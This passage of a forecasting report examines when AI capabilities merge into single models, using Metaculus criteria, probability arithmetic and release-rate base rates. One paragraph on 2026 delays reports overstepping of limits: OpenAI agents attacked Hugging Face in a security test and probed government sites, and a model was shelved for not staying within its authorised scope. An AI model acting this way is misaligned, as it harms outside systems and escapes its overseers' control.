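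Some of those 415 days could be due to merging, the other tests, or the time needed to organise a trial. The comparison is uneven, because only 61 people had answered the game question, compared with 1,674 for the unified one. Still, it suggests that the game alone did not hold the forecast back.

People who follow the question usually cite *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement together as the obstacles. One trader in the play-money market bet against success in 2025 because of both, and the essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* cites both to explain why the question stayed open. Its author tried OpenAI's Operator on games and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

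That author also thinks the question was settled "in spirit" in 2020, when OpenAI had GPT-3, a language model, and DeepMind had Agent57, a program that plays Atari games. But the requirement for a unified system was written to exclude separate systems like these. DeepMind's Gato combined both abilities in one set of weights in 2022, but not at the standard these tests require.

By late 2026, merging looks like a small part of the remaining delay. All four tests need only text and images as input and text or simple commands as output, which Astra already combines in one model. The question doesn't require the capabilities that are still hard to merge, such as producing speech or video. Nobody has published an attempt under the stated conditions, and no developer has been willing to claim success. A trial needs human judges for the Turing test and an agreed way to count hours of play, and a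 developer gains little commercially from passing an Atari test written in 2020.

Developers may also hesitate to say anything that people will read as a claim to have built general AI. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was general AI, and the answer was no.

Merging matters more for the stricter question. The betting site Manifold has a copy of it, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It includes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files. Astra doesn't accept audio, so OpenAI would need another model for audio, and judges would have to decide whether the combination still counted as one system. Some of Google's general models already accept audio, so this is less of an obstacle for Google.

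### What counts as unified?

Metaculus explains "unified" in two ways, which can lead to different answers. The first is a test of behaviour, in which the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays. The second concerns how the system is built. It should be a single system that applies to many problems, not one "cobbled together" from parts specialised for these tasks.

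If a developer fine-tuned one network on exactly these four tests, it would count as a merger in this report's strict sense, because it would have one set of weights and no specialised parts. If it could also talk about its play, it would satisfy the behavioural explanation. Someone who stresses "many problems" would still reject it, because a network that does only four things is not general in any useful way.

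The opposite case is a product with several sets of weights that is useful for almost everything.

| Candidate | One set of weights? | Unified under the Metaculus wording? |
|---|---|---|
| One network fine-tuned on the four tests | Yes | Disputed: integrated, but perhaps not applicable to many problems |
| A router between two general models | No | Probably, since neither part specialises in the tests |
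| A chatbot that hands the game to an Atari program | No | Probably not, even if the chatbot can describe the play |
| One general model with software that stores its notes | Yes | Probably |

Storing notes matters because a system has to *learn* the game. If developers teach it by reinforcement learning, its weights change, and the new training could interfere with the skills the earlier model used to pass the other tests. A strict judge would want the retrained model to take all four tests again. A model that learns by keeping notes keeps the same weights, so its other results still apply. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the surrounding software can contribute, and the term "software system" is broad enough to include that software.

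Under the original rules, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting how three people will read a definition from 2020. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still meet the stricter question's criteria. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 percent, though the market is tiny and its creator decides the outcome by personal judgment.

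### The arithmetic of joint requirements

Requiring every test at once lowers the probability, but by how much depends on whether the tests tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a forecaster gives one particular system chances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 of passing the four tests by some date, with the game as the hard one. The numbers are only an illustration. If the results are independent,

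$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 \approx 0.41$$

Without independence, the chances still set limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i - 3\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all four}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The chance that a system passes all four tests is at most 0.50, which is its chance of passing the hardest one, the game. It reaches that limit only if the system passes the other three every time it passes the game. The chance is lowest if no two failures ever occur together. In that case, the chances of failure (0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5) add up to a 0.70 chance of failing at least one test, which leaves a 0.30 chance of passing all four.

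Positive correlation between the tests moves the answer from 0.41 towards 0.50, and there are good reasons to expect such correlation. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Epoch AI's combined capability score is informative. This is partly because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Forecasts are similarly uncertain about the pace of progress, and if AI advances quickly over the next year, the chance of passing improves on every test.

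Scores on games and language tests are probably less correlated than scores on two language tests, as Gato's results on Atari boxing suggested. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the correlation between games and language has become stronger in recent general models, but results from one model can't establish a correlation.

To see how much correlation could matter, split the forecast into two steps:

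$$P(\text{all four}) = P(\text{game}) \times P(\text{other three} \mid \text{game})$$

If the tests are independent, the chance of passing the other three is 0.81, and a 0.5 chance of passing the game gives a total of 0.405. If a system that masters the game has a 0.95 chance of passing the other three, the total rises to 0.475. Keeping the tests independent but raising the chance of passing the game from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 0.73. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study the hardest test before the correlations between tests.

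The calculation also changes if the four chances refer to *any* system, because a different specialist could then pass each test. The upper limit stays at 0.50, but the lower limit falls from 0.30 to zero, and the forecaster has to multiply the estimate by the chance that somebody combines the abilities in time. Using the 50 to 80 percent suggested earlier for a new text-based pair within a year lowers the estimate from 0.41 to between 0.20 and 0.32. That reduction would be too large today, because general models already combine most of what the tests require.

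### Altman's promise to unify OpenAI's models

On 12 February 2025, Altman published a roadmap for OpenAI's next models. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) reported it as a plan to unify the company's models and remove the menu for choosing between them. In the original text, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote more cautiously that OpenAI wanted to unify its GPT models and its o-series reasoning models "by creating systems" that could use all its tools and know when to think for a long time. He also described GPT-5 as a system that would include o3.

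OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 176 days after the promise, as separate models behind a router. The table shows whether GPT-5 met the promise under each sense of "merged".

| Sense | Result | Days after the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| One product | Already true, since ChatGPT offered both kinds of model | 0 |
| Router | Kept with GPT-5 | 176 |
| One set of weights | Not with GPT-5; true of GPT-5.2 in the API | At most 302 |
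| Parity | Not established | – |
| Joint use | Not with GPT-5, whose router sent each request to one model or the other | – |

Altman kept the promise as literally worded. The phrase "magic unified intelligence" in the same post might suggest a single model, but that came up to four months later, and then only in the API.

Altman predicted the timing well. Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive, he answered "weeks / months", and GPT-5 arrived just under six months later. Two other details of the roadmap were wrong. OpenAI said it would no longer release o3 on its own, but did so in April 2025. It also said GPT-4.5 would be its last model without a chain of thought, but released GPT-4.1, which has no long reasoning, the same month. OpenAI kept to the broader plan even though it changed its plans for individual models within weeks.

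### Other promises of unified models

OpenAI and Google have made at least three similar promises since 2024, none with a calendar date.

| Promise | Timing given | Outcome in one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sep 2024: add image uploads to its o1 reasoning model | Planned | Kept after 84 days |
| OpenAI, Aug 2025: turn GPT-5's separate models into one | "In the near future" | Kept in the API after at most 126 days; models still separate in ChatGPT in March 2026 |
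| Google, May 2026: add image and audio output to Gemini Omni | "Soon" | Not kept after almost six months |

OpenAI also kept its image promise under the weaker product and router senses, because ChatGPT customers got the feature directly in o1. It promised to replace the GPT-5 router with one model, so a better router would not have been enough. Google could still satisfy the product sense for Omni by connecting its separate image and speech models to the same app, but it promised that Omni itself would produce images and speech. No published test shows parity in any of the three cases.

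The promises OpenAI kept involved text and image input, and the one still open involves producing pictures and sound, as the base rates would suggest. Three cases are too few to confirm the pattern, and two of them are already included in those base rates. Such promises are also hard to use as forecasts because their timing is vague. "Soon" has no date after which it is clearly wrong, whereas a Metaculus forecaster who predicted October 2025 was plainly too early.

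## How much weight should such a forecast get when models change every few weeks?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at a little over three months.

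Frequent model releases should shorten the wait for a merger, because each new model gives its developer another chance to combine two capabilities. But the faster models change, the less reliable a forecast based on past merge intervals becomes, because those intervals come from older models and methods.

### How fast are models changing?

Some changes of lead are too small to mean much. *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch AI recalculates all scores together, so a model's score can shift even when nobody has retested it. In the table Epoch AI published with its finding about GPT-4, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later Epoch AI table, Fable 5 leads by 0.8 points, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

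The dates in the later table also give 17 changes, with a median lead of 48 days. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times in 27 months.

The lead has changed hands at uneven intervals since June. Fable 5 held it for roughly 12 weeks, until about the start of September, longer than any other model since o1. GPT-6 Astra then took first place with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The lead also changed on a separate index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, when Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings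 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

A model stays available after it loses the lead. Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so customers can keep using it for at least a year even if a rival overtakes it within weeks.

A developer's own release rate matters more for mergers than the lead does, and that rate has been rising. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026. Twelve came out between 7 October and 18 November, or two a week, compared with about 0.8 a week earlier in the year.

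Many of these releases add no new chance for separate capabilities to merge into one model. OpenAI's 14 models on the list include three versions of GPT-5.6 released on the same day. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). Artificial Analysis (2026) says Google is releasing models increasingly often, but the model that prompted the remark, Gemini 4 Neon, was only slightly more capable than Carbon, and its main advantage was that it was cheaper to run.

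OpenAI released five models in 2026 by 20 November, counting only its most capable general models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The gaps between them average 64 days, or 5.7 releases a year.

### What do extra releases add?

Suppose that each major release has the same chance *q* of merging a given pair, and that the releases are independent. After *k* releases, the chance that the pair has merged is

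$$P = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

With *q* at 25 percent, a year with two releases gives a 44 percent chance and a year with four gives 68 percent.

The 25 percent is an assumption, but OpenAI's history suggests that it is about right for text-based pairs. GPT-5.4 completed three mergers at once. Leaving out mini, Pro, Codex and open-weight versions, it was OpenAI's third full-size general or reasoning model after the Codex line began, the fifth after GPT-4.1 introduced a million-token context, and the seventh after Operator introduced computer use. Those counts add up to 15 chances for three mergers, or 20 percent per release. At 5.7 releases a year, the chance of a merger within a year is 72 percent, close to the 71 percent calculated earlier from OpenAI's months of waiting. The two figures use some of the same mergers, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

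The weaker assumption is that releases are independent of one another. A million-token context may require a new base model, in which case every release built on the old base will lack it. Company plans also persist from one release to the next. If OpenAI has decided to keep speech in a separate model, counting six releases under that plan as six chances to merge speech would be a mistake.

The table compares three cases in which an average release has a 25 percent chance of having a given pair of capabilities merged. In the middle column, each base model is used for two releases, and either both have the merged pair or neither does. In the last column, half of all capability pairs have a 50 percent chance at each release, because the developer plans to merge them, and the other half have no chance.

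| Releases in a year | Independent | Two releases per base model | Half of pairs planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| 4 | 68% | 44% | 47% |
| 6 | 82% | 58% | 49% |

Tripling the number of releases nearly doubles the chance if the releases are independent, but adds only 11 percentage points if everything depends on the plan. If a company starts releasing models twice as often, a forecaster should raise the estimate by less than the formula implies, unless the company is also replacing its base models more often.

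### Release rates can also fall

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). It also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

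Shelving one model affected OpenAI's customers less than the news suggested. OpenAI lists two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, on 29 September and 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was 75 days, which is within the range of the year's three earlier gaps of 49, 77 and 56 days.

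A longer interruption would matter more. If OpenAI's rate fell from 5.7 to 2.8 major releases a year, a 20 percent chance per release would amount to a 47 percent chance per year instead of 72 percent. Forecasts that extend the autumn's pace through 2027 depend on no company having to stop for long, which is a risky assumption given that one company paused twice within two months.

### Giving older mergers less weight

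The record may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures were best described by two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch took care that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

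A break like this suggests that mergers from before the first reasoning models belong to a different period, but it doesn't show that mergers now happen faster. Epoch measured scores, mostly in programming and mathematics, and its fourth measure showed no acceleration. The merge intervals that began in 2025 were no shorter than those that began in 2024.

Dropping every case from before a fixed date is one solution, but it treats a merger from the week before the cutoff as worthless and one from the week after as fully relevant. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models one week before o1-preview appeared. A gradual discount avoids the problem. Each case gets the weight

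$$w = 2^{-\text{age}/\text{half-life}}$$

With a half-life of six months, a merger from six months ago counts half as much as one from today, and a merger from a year ago counts a quarter. If case *i* took $t_i$ months, the monthly rate becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i t_i}$$

and the chance of a merger within a year is $1 - e^{-12\lambda}$, as before.

Discounting has a cost, because the estimate then depends on fewer cases. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average:

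$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Two cases weighted 1 and 1 have an effective size of 2. If they are weighted 1 and 0.1, the effective size is 1.2, because the second case adds little.

The next table applies this to the ten text-based mergers since 2024, then adds OpenAI's two older ones (code with conversation, and images with language). Ages run from each merger to 20 November 2026. The last column counts GPT-5.4's three mergers as one event.

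| Half-life | One-year chance, ten mergers | One-year chance, twelve mergers | Effective size, twelve mergers | Effective size, GPT-5.4 counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 80% | 70% | 12 | 8.0 |
| 24 months | 77% | 72% | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| 6 months | 73% | 73% | 7.5 | 4.0 |

Giving older mergers less weight changes the estimate only a little. For the ten recent mergers, it lowers the estimate, because three of the fastest are also among the oldest. A forecaster who trusts recent evidence more should therefore expect slightly longer waits, despite the faster releases. Including the two pre-2024 cases changes the estimate by ten points if all cases count equally, but makes no difference if a case's weight halves every six months.

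The loss of information is more serious, because an effective sample size of four is very small. If three of four independent pairs had merged within a year, the 95 percent range for the true rate would run from 19 to 99 percent.

The result also depends on whether the discount applies to whole cases or to individual months of waiting. Weighting each month by its age, with a six-month half-life, gives 89 percent for the ten mergers. This version is more sensitive to the most recent months, for which the record contains no text-based pair that is still waiting. Some such pairs are probably missing from the record, so 89 percent is likely too high.

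Discounting fails altogether for speech, images, video and robots, because that group has only two mergers, from May 2024 and March 2025. If the pairs that haven't merged keep their full weight, a half-life of 24 months lowers the one-year chance of a merger from 14 to 8 percent. With a half-life of six months, the two mergers together count for 0.13 of a merger and the chance falls to 1 percent. That drop comes from discounting nearly all the evidence that these mergers can happen, not from any change that made them less likely, so the undiscounted 14 percent is a better starting point.

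### Adding specific evidence

A base rate ignores whatever is particular to the pair. Bayes' rule gives a way to include it. First, convert the probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{merger by the deadline})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no merger by the deadline})}$$

Suppose that 60 percent of developers who merge a pair of capabilities within a year announce the plan beforehand, and that 20 percent of developers who don't merge the pair announce one too. An announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 14 percent forecast to 33 percent and a 65 percent forecast to 85 percent. Both rates are invented, because the record contains too few announced plans to estimate them.

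How strongly a roadmap supports a forecast of a merger depends on its wording. Altman could keep his promise with a router between separate models, so the promise was weaker evidence for a merger than a commitment to one set of weights would have been.

A published training method should usually get a likelihood ratio close to 1, because developers can read it whether they plan to merge their models or keep them separate. For example, any developer can read how DeepSeek distils more than ten specialists into one model. A method would be informative if the developer in question had published it for exactly the pair being forecast.

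A known obstacle should get a ratio below 1 only if the base rate doesn't already reflect it. The need for fast replies helped keep speech separate in the cases behind the 14 percent base rate, so lowering that figure for the same reason would count the obstacle twice. Counting ten news articles about one roadmap as ten pieces of evidence would have the opposite effect, making the forecast too high.

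### A worked forecast: robot control at Google

Google sells general Gemini models and separate models for controlling robots, so they are a good test of the method. The question to forecast is whether Google will offer ordinary customers a leading general Gemini model for controlling robots by 20 November 2027. The model's own output would have to determine the robot's movements, with no second AI model in between. Ordinary software could translate the output into motor signals, and a public preview would count.

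The starting point is 14 percent, or odds of 0.163. This figure already accounts for the 39 months Google has had both capabilities, so that wait isn't a separate reason to lower it.

The strongest new evidence comes from a competitor's model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a general model that takes in text and images and produces only text. It scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots and improved even on robot tasks it had never been trained to do.

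The result weakens the explanation that robot control has stayed separate because developers have too little robot data to teach it to a general model. If general models can learn the skill from other training, Google is also more likely to merge robot control into its general model. But Anthropic's result is self-reported and comes from a simulation, and Google may have commercial reasons to wait. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems reasonable.

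Google DeepMind's separate model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is also doing well. PYMNTS reports that it sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. Such success reduces the pressure to merge, because customers can already buy what they need. But it is weak evidence, since OpenAI released its best Codex specialist only a month before GPT-5.4 replaced that line. A ratio of 0.8 allows for a small effect.

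$$0.163 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.26, \qquad \frac{0.26}{1.26} \approx 21\%$$

Rounded to avoid false precision, the forecast on 20 November 2026 is a 20 percent chance of this merger by 20 November 2027.

The forecast also needs an expiry date, after which nobody should quote it without recalculating. Here that is 20 May 2027. It should expire sooner if Google releases a new generation of Gemini or announces a plan for its robot models, because either event could change the estimate more than months of waiting. If nothing relevant has happened by May, a constant hazard leaves an 11 percent chance for the remaining six months:

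$$1 - (1-0.20)^{6/12} \approx 11\%$$

A forecaster who still quoted 20 percent for November 2027 would be giving almost twice the probability that the method supports. A new forecast with a May 2028 deadline would again be about 20 percent.

The likelihood ratios are judgments, and other reasonable values give very different answers. Starting from 8 percent and giving no weight to Fable's result leads to 7 percent. Starting from 27 percent, the figure if Google's Omni and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 count as mergers, and giving Fable's result a ratio of 4 leads to 54 percent. Writing the steps down still lets two people who disagree see whether they differ about the past cases or about what the new evidence means.

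### How much should the base rate count?

The best argument for base rates is that persuasive stories about AI are easy to find. Alex Albert of Anthropic responded to the Fable 5.2 results by predicting that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", referring to the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. He may be right, but by the same reasoning one would have expected speech to stay in OpenAI's main model after GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed it. A forecaster who starts from 14 percent has to ask how much one impressive result should change that estimate, and is less likely to jump to near certainty.

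Critics can object that this approach relies on few cases, partly chosen with hindsight, from an industry that keeps changing. The small effective sample sizes support this objection. Base rates are also slow to reflect fundamental changes. Someone extending the earlier trend in Epoch's index in August 2024 would have expected about 6 points a year, but the frontier has since gained 14.

Forecasters' results give some support to both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark scores that the institute's median expert has been expecting much too little progress. A forecaster who relied on past rates of progress would tend to make that mistake.

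Forecasters have also expected unified systems too early, with a Metaculus median that was once October 2025. This is compatible with experts being too cautious about benchmarks, because benchmark scores depend mostly on how good models become, while a unified system also depends on what companies choose to combine and whether anyone runs the required test. Experts' caution about benchmarks is therefore a good reason to expect each separate capability sooner than forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect mergers sooner.

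High benchmark scores can also make models look more complete than they are. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led its index. If a forecast requires capabilities to work together on whole jobs, a new leader every seven weeks is poor evidence of how close models are to doing that.

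One way to choose the weight is to treat a forecaster's own judgment as if it were worth a number of past cases. If the base rate *b* comes from *n* effective cases, and the forecaster's judgment *j* is worth *m* cases, the combined estimate is

$$p = \frac{n\,b + m\,j}{n + m}$$

For text-based pairs, the most cautious count above gives *n* = 4 and *b* = 73 percent. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is 50 percent. If they know the company well enough to count that estimate as four cases, it gets the same weight as the base rate, and the combined forecast is 62 percent. If they have only a general impression, they might count it as one case, which gives 68 percent. This formula replaces the likelihood ratios when the specific knowledge is too vague to divide into separate pieces of evidence. Using both for the same knowledge would count it twice.

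The difference between the two groups of capabilities is more reliable than either percentage, because it stays large with or without a discount. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a new specialist coding model will merge into its developer's general model before a new video generator does, while remaining very unsure when either will happen.
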